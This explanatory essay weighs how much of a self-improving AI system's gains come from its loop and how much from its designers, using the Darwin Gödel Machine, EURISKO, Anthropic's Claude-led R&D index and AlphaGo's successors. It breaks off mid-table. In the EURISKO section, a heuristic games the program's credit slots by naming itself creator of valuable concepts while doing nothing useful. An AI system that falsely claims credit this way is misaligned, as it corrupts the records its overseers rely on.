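# How to divide credit for improvement between a self-improvement loop and its designers

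## What dividing the credit means

A self-improvement loop is a process that repeatedly proposes changes to an AI system, tests them and builds on those it keeps. The changes may be to a trained model or to the code around it. The idea is much older than any working example. The mathematician I. J. Good discussed machines that design more capable machines in 1966, and in 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Most of the engineering is very recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers posted since 2024, 74% of them from 2026.

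People write the program that a self-improvement loop starts from, choose the prompts, decide what the loop may change, and write the test that scores each change. Together, these contributions are called designer input. When a system's score rises, some of the rise comes from designer input, some from the loop, and often a good deal from the two together, which makes the credit hard to divide.

### One turn of a loop

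*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built its loop around a deliberately simple coding agent. The base model, meaning the trained model that the loop starts from or calls, was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights stayed the same throughout. The scaffold (many papers say "harness") is the code around the model that gives it tools, prompts and a workflow. Here it consisted of two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files, and a prompt containing the problem to solve.

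In each turn, the program picks one agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent then attempts tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a mediocre agent may have strong descendants. Over 80 turns, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

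The improver is the part that proposes and makes the changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent rewrites itself, so an agent that codes better may also be a better improver. An earlier system, ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), has a separate improver, a fixed "meta agent" that writes other agents. The evaluator is the program or test that scores each candidate. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is SWE-bench and the code that runs it. The search space is the set of changes the loop can produce. In the same system, it includes any Python program the agent could turn itself into, but not the model's weights, the archive or the rule for picking parents.

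The designers of this fairly simple loop therefore supplied:

- the choice of base model
- the starting program, with its two tools
- the prompts, including the instruction to read the logs and propose a feature
- the benchmark, and the plan of testing each agent on 10 tasks before spending more on the promising ones
- the rule for picking parents, which favours high scorers with few descendants
- the condition for entering the archive
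- the number of turns

Some of these inputs are easy to overlook as contributions. Zhang and colleagues kept the starting agent plain so that improvement would show clearly. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but a plain start also leaves more easy gains for the loop to find. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, began with a more elaborate agent, which had sub-agents and an overseer model that checked on the work every 30 seconds by default. They reported a rise from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks. Their scoring formula gave half its weight to benchmark results and a quarter each to low cost and short running time, and other weights could have favoured other agents. At the ninth iteration their agent wrote itself a tool that finds where a piece of code is defined by parsing Python syntax. Robeyns and colleagues remark that the agent may have exploited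 the fact that the test tasks were mostly in Python. The loop produced the tool, but the designers' choice of tasks made it useful.

It is hard to know in advance which inputs matter most. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) left benchmark scores out of the loop. Their agent writes several changes to itself, compares the resulting code and merges the changes that fit together. On 60 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, it improved from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses scores, reached 86.7%, a difference of less than one task. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks that each new version still works, performance collapsed. The two methods differ in more than their use of scores, so comparing them does not isolate the value of scoring. Still, the results suggest that a simple check can matter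 more than a resource-intensive evaluator.

Designers can also hand over more of the work. *FreeEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that runs its own improvement campaign without a human-designed loop, and that matched or beat hand-designed loops in four environments. But most of the gain from an unattended loop may still come from what people put in beforehand. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) grades automation by how little external data and how few auxiliary models a loop still needs. This grade records which inputs are present but doesn't measure how much each contributes to the gain.

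### The counterfactual question

To measure a contribution, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Epidemiologists have used this idea for decades. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a disease as something without which the disease would not have occurred when it did, other conditions being equal. For a self-improvement loop, we similarly ask how much of the gain would remain if a given input were absent, and what would replace that input.

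How much credit a loop gets depends on what would have been done without it. Robeyns and colleagues spent about $7,000 on model calls over 15 iterations. If they would otherwise have left the starting agent alone, which scored 17%, the loop gets credit for the whole rise. But they could also have spent the $7,000 on an engineer, or on letting the starting agent attempt every task many times. Either might have raised the score, which would make the loop's contribution smaller. None of these comparisons is correct in general, so a claim about what a loop contributed is incomplete unless it names the alternative.

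Removing an input entirely is not always a sensible way to measure its contribution. Without a base model, the agent scores nothing, so the entire gain depends on the model. Rothman and Greenland point out that this method credits any factor present in every causal mechanism with 100% of the effect. That is correct but not very useful, and swapping in a weaker model is more informative.

Noise also makes credit harder to divide. In the run by Robeyns and colleagues, the SWE-bench score went from 44% to 27% to 53% in three successive iterations. When scores on 50 tasks swing that much, a single run without a part shows little about how much that part contributed.

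### Past gains, future gains and recognition

"Who gets the credit?" can mean who caused a gain that has already happened, who would cause the next one, or who deserves recognition. People easily shift from one meaning to another.

*When AI builds itself* reports an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents running on its Claude models an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap they could close between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents therefore deserve a large part of the credit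 for that gain. This does not mean they would produce the next gain on their own, since somebody would have to choose the next problem and write the next rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The credit a loop has earned can be a poor guide to what it will contribute later, even when nobody changes the loop. Robeyns and colleagues' method tripled a score on programming tasks, but they also ran the system on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Its reasoning model, o3-mini, already scored 87% and 79% on those tests by itself, and the complete agent averaged 76% at the start. There was almost nothing left for the method to improve, and the iterations added little.

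Recognition depends on effort, intention and custom as well as on causes. A lucky typo can cause a gain without anyone deserving recognition for it. Courts make a similar distinction when they assign responsibility to one "proximate" cause among many. Experiments can help answer the two causal questions, about the past and the future, but they cannot settle who deserves recognition.

Forecasters need an answer to the question about the next gain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the argument that AI able to do all the work of AI research would produce better AI researchers, which would produce better ones still. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects automated research to compress so much progress into a single year that AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2030. Naam (2026)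 is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Anthropic distinguishes possible futures partly by whether humans still set research directions and judge results. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between fully autonomous self-improvement, which could be faster than exponential, and loops that include people, which are arguably running already. These forecasts depend on what loops do without people, but almost all the published evidence comes from loops that people are involved in. In nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed, humans still audit the outcomes.

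### An invented example

Suppose designers write a set of hints for a coding system and also run a self-improvement loop on it. They test the system with neither, with each alone, and with both. The figures are made up, although 20 and 50 also happen to be the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting and final scores.

| | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Without hints | 20 | 25 |
| With hints | 30 | 50 |

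The total gain is 30 points. Removing the hints from the complete system lowers the score from 50 to 25, a loss of 25. Removing only the loop lowers it from 50 to 30, a loss of 20. The two losses add up to 45 points, which is more than the total gain.

On their own, the hints add 10 points and the loop adds 5, so one would expect the system to score 35 with both, but it scores 50. The extra 15 points are the interaction, the part of a gain that appears only when two inputs are present together. Perhaps the hints lead the loop to try changes that it would not have tried otherwise. Removing either input eliminates those 15 points, so adding up the losses counts them twice.

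The loop's share of the 30-point gain depends on how credit is defined. The loop adds 5 points by itself, or 17% of the gain, but the complete system loses 20 points without it, or 67%. Both figures come from the same four scores, and more runs would not settle which one to use. Choosing a percentage also requires a rule for crediting the interaction between the loop and the hints, and that rule depends on what the number is for. A company that already has the hints and is deciding whether to pay for a loop should use the 20 points, while a forecaster who wants to know what loops do without human guidance should use the 5.

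Epidemiologists face the same difficulty. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. In the last group, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol. They also describe a dispute from the 1970s, when US government scientists proposed that as much as 40% of cancer came from exposures at work. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. The objection fails because one case can have several causes, so the sum of the shares has no upper limit. For the same reason, if 83% of a gain disappears without the designers' hints (25 of 30 points in the example), the loop's share can still be more than 17%.

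The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. In the cancer table, adding the separate effects gives an expected rate of 6, half of the actual 12. On a ratio scale there is no excess, because drinking triples the rate, smoking quadruples it, and the two together multiply it by twelve. Averages can also hide an interaction completely. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes two people, one who falls ill after either of two exposures and one who falls ill only after both. Each exposure alone makes half the group ill and the two together make everyone ill, so the effects seem to add up. A benchmark score is also an average, so it could show no interaction between hints and loop even though some tasks needed both.

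In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin doubted that entangled causes can have shares at all. If two men lay bricks, one can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each lays, but if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin was criticizing the habit of dividing human traits between genes and environment, and he added that any such division holds only for the population in which it was measured. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait of certain fowl that requires both the right genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will call the trait genetic, while a farmer who feeds different types of corn to one susceptible strain will attribute it to diet.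 Likewise, a laboratory that tries many loops with one set of prompts may conclude that the loop matters most, while another that tries many prompts with one loop may conclude that the prompts do.

Lewontin's objection is strongest against a single percentage presented as a fact about the system. It doesn't affect the four scores in the invented example, and a reader who has all four can calculate the shares under any rule for dividing credit.

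### The methods

The easiest method is to ask the designers. They know what they put into the loop and what came out, so they can estimate which ideas came from them and which came from the loop, usually without testing what happens when an idea is left out.

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and measures the drop in performance. It shows how much the finished system depends on that part, as long as the system still runs without it.

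A baseline is a simpler method that researchers run for comparison. A compute-matched baseline has the same budget as the loop, measured in money, evaluations, tokens or time. It shows whether the loop did better than a simpler use of the same resources, such as best-of-n, which draws n independent attempts and keeps the one that scores best.

Researchers can measure the information an input provides, in bits, by how much more likely it makes success. They can use this measure to estimate how much of the answer the designers had built into the problem before the loop began.

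Shapley values divide the whole gain, including the effect of interactions between contributors, by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Readers who accept this rule can use it to turn a table like the one above into percentages that sum to 100.

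## The builders' own estimates, from EURISKO to Claude

In 1981 Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford, won the US championship of the war game Traveller with a fleet that his program EURISKO had largely designed. He later split the credit "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and said neither could have won alone. This is an early example of a builder's estimate, and enough is known about the program to examine what the split could mean.

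### How EURISKO won

EURISKO grew out of an earlier program called AM, short for Automated Mathematician. Johnson (1984) recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to study the inverse of an interesting function. By altering and combining concepts, AM arrived at the natural numbers, then at addition, multiplication, divisors and primes. After about 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts began to fall, from 62.5% to less than 10%, and AM started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for number theory. He added some new ones by hand, which helped slightly.

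Lenat let EURISKO work on its heuristics too, which made it an early self-improvement loop. The program stored each heuristic as a list of named slots, like any other concept, so heuristics could create, change and re-rate other heuristics.

Traveller players design a fleet of up to about 100 ships on a budget of one trillion credits, weighing some fifty factors for each ship. Lenat had never played the game. He talked to people about it and gave EURISKO 146 of its concepts, including Acceleration and Meson Gun. The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them, analysed the results and adjusted the designs. It also adjusted the worth it assigned to each concept. Energy Gun started at 500 out of 1,000 and dropped to 100 after EURISKO found that ships could easily carry enough armour to withstand it.

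This went on for weeks, over about 10,000 simulated battles lasting two to thirty minutes each. Lenat left the program running overnight. In the morning he read the results, favored the conjectures that looked most fruitful, and removed mistakes.

Most of the human entrants built about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In its first battle it lost 50 ships and destroyed all but one of its opponent's. Lenat won again in 1982, although the organisers had changed the rules and published the new ones only about a week beforehand. They then told him they would end the tournament if he entered and won a third time.

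### What the 60 could measure

In the passage Johnson quotes, Lenat wrote that the program came up with all the innovative designs and design rules, and that it recognised the significance of most of them. Lenat noticed the rest, and he caught occasional flaws in the rules that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time. From this description, one might expect the program to get the larger share. Lenat may also have been counting his preparation, which included the 146 concepts, the first heuristics and years of work on the program, or he may have thought the morning sessions mattered more than the description suggests.

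Lenat's 60/40 split is hard to read as an answer to the counterfactual question. If neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone, each is counterfactually responsible for 100% of the win, while Shapley values would give each 50%. His figure looks more like a judgement about effort, or about who had the better ideas, and there is no agreed unit for measuring either.

A finer measure of success than the tournament result would help, such as how many of 100 simulated battles a fleet would win against typical human fleets. One could then compare the final fleet's score with that of a fleet designed without the morning sessions. Several kinds of record could then have been used to test the estimate.

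EURISKO kept its own record of credit, in a slot called My Creator that every concept had. At the start of the Traveller work, all these slots contained Lenat's name, and as the program ran, more and more of them contained the name of a heuristic. Counting the names at the end would show what fraction of the concepts the program had made, but not how much those concepts mattered. Heuristics that Lenat wrote had also produced many of them, directly or indirectly. Heuristics could also falsify the record. During one run, Lenat noticed a new heuristic whose worth kept rising although it did nothing useful. It looked for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

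A log of Lenat's morning decisions would have been more useful, because someone could then have repeated the run without them, as an ablation of the human editor. This would have been slow on the computers of the time. Even at two minutes each, 10,000 battles take 333 hours, or about two weeks without a break on one computer, and a fair comparison would need several runs.

The most informative missing experiment would probably be to run a program without heuristics that varies fleets at random and keeps the winners over the same 10,000 battles. If it found a fleet about as good as EURISKO's, most of the credit would go to the decision to test thousands of fleets by simulation. Lenat made that decision, so his share might be well above 60%. Otherwise, EURISKO's heuristics would deserve more credit.

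Later recollections cannot replace these records. The online commenter jonoff compared Johnson's description of the winning fleet with one that Lenat gave in a 2009 magazine article. In Lenat's version, the ships had powerful weapons but no defence, and a single hit would sink them, which contradicts Johnson's account on the main idea of the design. Johnson's account is much closer to the event and probably more reliable, and Lenat's memory of the design seems to have changed.

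### AM and the help it got from Lisp

A builder can also overlook a contribution completely. Lenat first saw AM's heuristics as the source of its power, but by the time of *EURISKO* (1983), he believed that much of AM's success came from the programming language he had written it in.

AM stored each mathematical concept as a short Lisp program that checks whether something is an example of the concept. It made new concepts by editing these programs, for example by removing an argument or replacing one function with another. John McCarthy had designed Lisp with close ties to the foundations of mathematics, so a small edit to the program for a useful concept often produced another useful concept. For instance, changing a program that multiplies two numbers so that it uses the same number twice gives squaring.

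Lenat understood this only after he applied the same kinds of edit to heuristics written in Lisp. The results were almost always useless or worse, because Lisp has no such relationship with heuristics. He then developed a language that spreads each heuristic over dozens of slots, and small changes usually made sense again. EURISKO's ability to improve its heuristics therefore depended on a human choice of representation. Lenat had also hoped that the program would rewrite its own code for choosing what to work on next, but he reports that this always led to bugs.

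Two outside critics, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, argued in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984) that the program's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance. If readers cannot tell which rules produced a discovery, they cannot tell how much of it the programmer had written into the rules. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), and in a longer reply to the critique a year later, Lenat and Brown credited much of AM's success to the match between Lisp and mathematics.

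Their explanation takes credit away from the heuristics, though it doesn't show how much. One could measure this by running AM with its Lisp edits but without its heuristics and counting the good concepts. The explanation also gives some credit to McCarthy, who gets none when credit is divided only between Lenat and his program. Builders list the inputs they remember choosing, and Lisp was the usual language for AI research at the time, so it would have been easy to overlook as an input.

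### Claude's 26%

Lenat was judging one project that he knew in detail. Nobody knows a whole company that well, so Anthropic developed a procedure for making the estimate. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways to track, among other things, how far AI is building the next version of itself. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), a Reuters story published by KSL, gives the earlier figure as 1% in March.

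The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI, which wanted to track the automation of AI research task by task. Economists usually use a standard catalogue of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, but Epoch AI found those tasks much too broad for this purpose. On the scale Anthropic used, AI "collaborates" with people at level 3, "leads" at level 4 and works fully autonomously at level 5. Wheatley (2026) writes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that AI moves from collaborating to leading by making more of the consequential decisions, such as what direction the research should take. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

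Park (2026), in a Korean-language article on Anthropic's three metrics, gives the share of work at each level, from which the share at level 3 follows by subtraction:

| Claude's role | Share of AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous (level 5) | 0% |
| Leads (level 4) | 26% |
| Collaborates (level 3) | more than 64% |
| Anything less | less than 10% |

Most of the work is in the third row, where people and Claude do it together, and the scale does not divide the credit for it. The same ratings therefore support saying either that Claude leads about a quarter of the work or that it has a substantial part in more than nine tenths of it.

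Claude's contribution may have grown much less than the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests, because a task counts towards the figure only when it crosses the line between collaborating and leading. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a large number of them over it by August.

Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. A Claude model judging Claude's role could be too generous or too strict, and the error might be larger for research decisions than for routine coding. Park writes that to check the index, outsiders would need a method that all companies share and a test of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic held a workshop where outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements, and it plans to give independent evaluators about the same access as its internal risk teams. A simple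 check would be to have people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

Any such percentage also depends on what counts as one piece of work. Suppose a researcher's week contains nine bugs that each take an hour to fix and one experiment that takes nine hours to design. If Claude leads the bug fixes and the researcher leads the design, Claude leads 90% of the tasks but only 50% of the hours.

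### Why a share of work is not a share of the gain

The more widely quoted figure is the share of code that Claude writes. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That share is much higher than 26% because it measures something narrower. An engineer can decide what to build, explain it to Claude and check the result, and Claude will still have written all the code.

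Neither figure measures how much of the improvement in Anthropic's models is due to Claude. In the invented week above, the next model might improve only because of the experiment, in which case Claude's 90% of the tasks would have added little. Or the experiment might have failed without the bug fixes, so that both were necessary. Models also improve because companies buy more computing power, which a division of labour between people and AI leaves out.

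An AI's share of the work also doesn't show what would have happened without it. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, an earlier study by the company, addressed this for one group of tasks. According to a third-party summary, 27% of the work that staff did with Claude's help would not have happened without it. Much of that work consisted of small fixes and optional tools that had not been worth anyone's time before. People would have done the other 73% anyway, so Claude's contribution there was whatever time it saved or quality it added. A commenter on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research called the fraction of work done by AIs "relatively useless" because having AI changes which work a company does.

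Bottlenecks further weaken the connection between the share of code AI writes and how fast a project goes. If writing code took half the time on a project and AI wrote all of it instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law. The Decoder, a news site, reports that human review of the code is the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

Estimates of how much progress additional code produces vary widely. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, assumed that each line was worth as much as before and applied several standard economic models. Under all of them, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion and says some colleagues disagree. An earlier post on Redwood Research's blog argued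 that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. The disagreement is mostly about the value of the additional code, which line counts don't measure.

The second conversion, from staff productivity to better models, is just as uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes an Anthropic estimate about Claude Mythos, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic had concluded that doubling its overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. The post's author guesses that a fivefold speed-up of each worker would be enough, and believes that a forecasting model from another group, the AI Futures Project, would require about eightfold. A true fourfold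 gain would come close to doubling progress if the fivefold figure is right, but would do much less if the fortyfold figure is right.

Other estimates skip the conversions and try to measure the speed of progress directly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR then examined the company's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI.

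The two results are compatible because they use different comparisons. Anthropic compared its research with the same research without AI, while METR compared this year with last year, when the company already had AI help and had different staff and computing power. Only the first comparison isolates what AI adds, but no one has observed a present-day Anthropic without AI. The public also cannot examine the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

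### Why builders' estimates are still useful

Builders have interests that can bias their estimates. Lenat was describing his own invention. Anthropic published its index when it was about to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to make Claude look powerful. Its chief executive was also calling for slower AI development that month, which is a reason to make the pace look alarming. People can also misjudge their own productivity in good faith. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

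But builders' estimates take little effort to produce. Once a company has a scale and a judge, it can rate every month's work and follow the trend, which is easier to trust than any single figure because a judge that always rates Claude a little too high will inflate every month's rating by a similar amount. For the comparison to work, the company has to keep the same judge, scale and list of tasks. If it replaces the judge with a newer model halfway through, it may end up measuring the difference between the judges.

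Builders also give estimates for work that nobody can repeat as an experiment. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Even there, it would be very hard to test how much Claude contributed to its successor. Anthropic would have to build the successor twice, once with Claude's help and once without, and keep the second team from learning what the first had found.

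## Removing human knowledge from AlphaGo

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rebuilt its Go program several times, each time with less human knowledge. It published AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero between 2016 and 2019. DeepMind (2017) explained that human knowledge can be too expensive, unreliable or unavailable. The sequence is the best-known case of people taking designer input out of a self-improvement loop. However, DeepMind usually changed several things at once, so it is clearer that a program can do without an input than how much that input had contributed.

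### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and the one who controls more of it at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first AlphaGo, which was trained in stages. A neural network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. A copy of that network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. Another network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position.

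During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves and concentrates on those that have turned out well so far. It also used "rollouts", in which a fast, crude move-picker plays the game to its end. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

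Even in this first system, the value of the human games depended on the rest of the program. Without search, the network refined by self-play won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only to imitate people. Inside AlphaGo's search, however, the imitation network worked better. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose among a variety of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the other network to concentrate on the single best one.

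AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from random weights and replaced the games with a loop. The program plays itself and runs a tree search before every move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, so the network trains to imitate the search, which makes the next search stronger. Training minimises

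l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's prediction of the result and z is the actual result, +1 or −1. The network's move probabilities are p, and the search's are π. The last term keeps the weights θ small. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. Both training targets depend on something people wrote, z on the scoring rules and π on the search procedure.

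After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 of Google's TPU chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48. But its designers had also dropped the rollouts and hand-made input features, merged the two networks into one, and adopted a residual network, a deeper design from image recognition in which each block adds its output to its input. We can't tell from the match result alone which of these changes mattered.

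### Separating the data from the architecture

Silver and colleagues therefore trained a second network with the same architecture on human games, mostly by amateurs. It predicted 54% of professionals' moves, against 49% for the self-play network. It was also the stronger player at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours of self-play.

This comparison doesn't show whether human games would still help as a starting point for self-play. The closest evidence is AlphaGo Master, which used the same architecture, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games and kept the hand-made features and the rollouts. Master was rated 4,858 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185 and beat Master 89–11. Any difference in network size or training time would affect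 this 327-point gap, so it doesn't show that human knowledge had become a handicap. The effect of the human games also can't be separated from that of the features and rollouts.

To test the architecture separately, the team trained four designs on the same 2 million self-play games. Each design either used separate networks to choose moves and judge positions, as AlphaGo Lee did, or combined them into one, and its layers were either plain or residual. Residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added about 600 more.

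Roughly 1,200 points came from people's decisions about network design. The finished AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. These figures come from different conditions, so the difference between them is not the value of self-play. But better human engineering probably produced a large part of the improvement that coincided with removing the human games.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped techniques that only work in Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning, so AlphaGo Zero had trained on all eight versions of each position and rotated positions at random during its search. Chess has no such symmetry, so AlphaZero did neither, and its network had to learn the symmetry of Go from its games. AlphaZero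 also used the same search settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and it updated one network continually, without the 55% test. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to the chess program Stockfish and eight to the shogi program Elmo, and it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40.

*Learning to Play* (2026) calls the Go result interesting because AlphaZero did not use the symmetries. But AlphaZero had also played 21 million games of Go to AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million, and it trained on batches twice as large. The additional data may have more than made up for any loss from dropping the symmetries. There was such a loss in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), where a network's accuracy at predicting human moves fell from 36.8% to 35.0% without its built-in treatment of reflections, the largest drop from removing any one of five techniques.

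AlphaZero's search still used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) replaced these uses of the rules with a model that the program, MuZero, learned from play. One part of the model turns the board into an internal state, another predicts the next state and any reward after a move, and a third predicts good moves and the likely result. The internal state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as the predictions match what happens in real games.

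MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a somewhat smaller network (16 residual blocks to AlphaZero's 20). It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games. According to the paper's abstract, MuZero achieved its board-game results without any knowledge of the rules. That is true of the planning inside the search, but the real games followed rules that people had programmed. MuZero received the list of legal moves in the current position and the result at the end of the game.

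### Marcus's objection

After all these removals, people still supplied:

- the tree search, including the formula that balances promising moves against unexplored ones
- the type of network, with convolutional layers that look for the same local patterns all over the board
- the encoding of the board, which for chess in AlphaZero has 119 layers, some of them for castling rights and repeated positions
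- the scoring, which for Go uses a version of the rules that gives a clear result even when a game stops early
- the tuning, including learning rates, exploration noise and search settings
- the self-play procedure itself, which none of the programs could change

The psychologist Gary Marcus considered such inputs a reason to reject the claim that AlphaGo Zero had started "tabula rasa" (as a blank slate). *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) divides an agent's ability into three built-in sources (algorithms, ways of representing things, and knowledge) and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing built in, but AlphaGo Zero had tree search, convolution, the board and the rules. Even leaving out board symmetries for chess presumably required someone who knew that chess lacks them.

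Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games, which had no built-in rules, no tree search and no game-specific encoding beyond the screen, the score and the joystick moves. He thinks that system probably could not have mastered Go. If he is right, part of AlphaGo Zero's advantage came from its additional built-in structure.

One can reply that most of this structure is general-purpose. Silver and colleagues had described AlphaZero's tree search that way a month before Marcus's paper, and had used one algorithm for three board games. MuZero later strengthened this reply by playing Atari games as well. Marcus had predicted that one system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than the existing system for either. He was arguably right, since MuZero kept the tree search and added a component for learning a model of the game.

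Measurements support Marcus's view that search is important. AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055 when it picked moves without searching, more than 2,000 points below the complete program. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action without looking ahead. This version learned more slowly than standard MuZero and reached a much lower final score.

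Tree search is general-purpose, because it applies widely, and also built-in, because AlphaGo Zero's designers supplied it. Credit for its part in AlphaGo Zero's past gains therefore goes to the designers, however general it is. Its generality matters more to a forecaster, because nobody has to invent tree search again for the next board game.

Marcus also questions the strategy of starting with a successful system and removing as much as possible. A smaller set of built-in parts isn't necessarily better, and success with a small set on board games doesn't mean the same set is enough for other tasks.

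### KataGo and the price of a removed input

A cleaner experiment removes one input at a time from the same program. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) did this with KataGo, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method and also begins with random play. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with about 74 years for ELF, a roughly 50-fold reduction.

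To find out where the saving came from, Wu retrained KataGo for about two days at a time, leaving out a different technique each time and keeping the other settings the same. The compute multiplier in the last column is how many times as much compute the program needs to reach the same strength without that technique.

| Technique removed | What it does | Elo without it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
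| None | | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Ownership and score targets | The network also predicts who will own each point of the board and the final margin | 1,139 | 1.65 |
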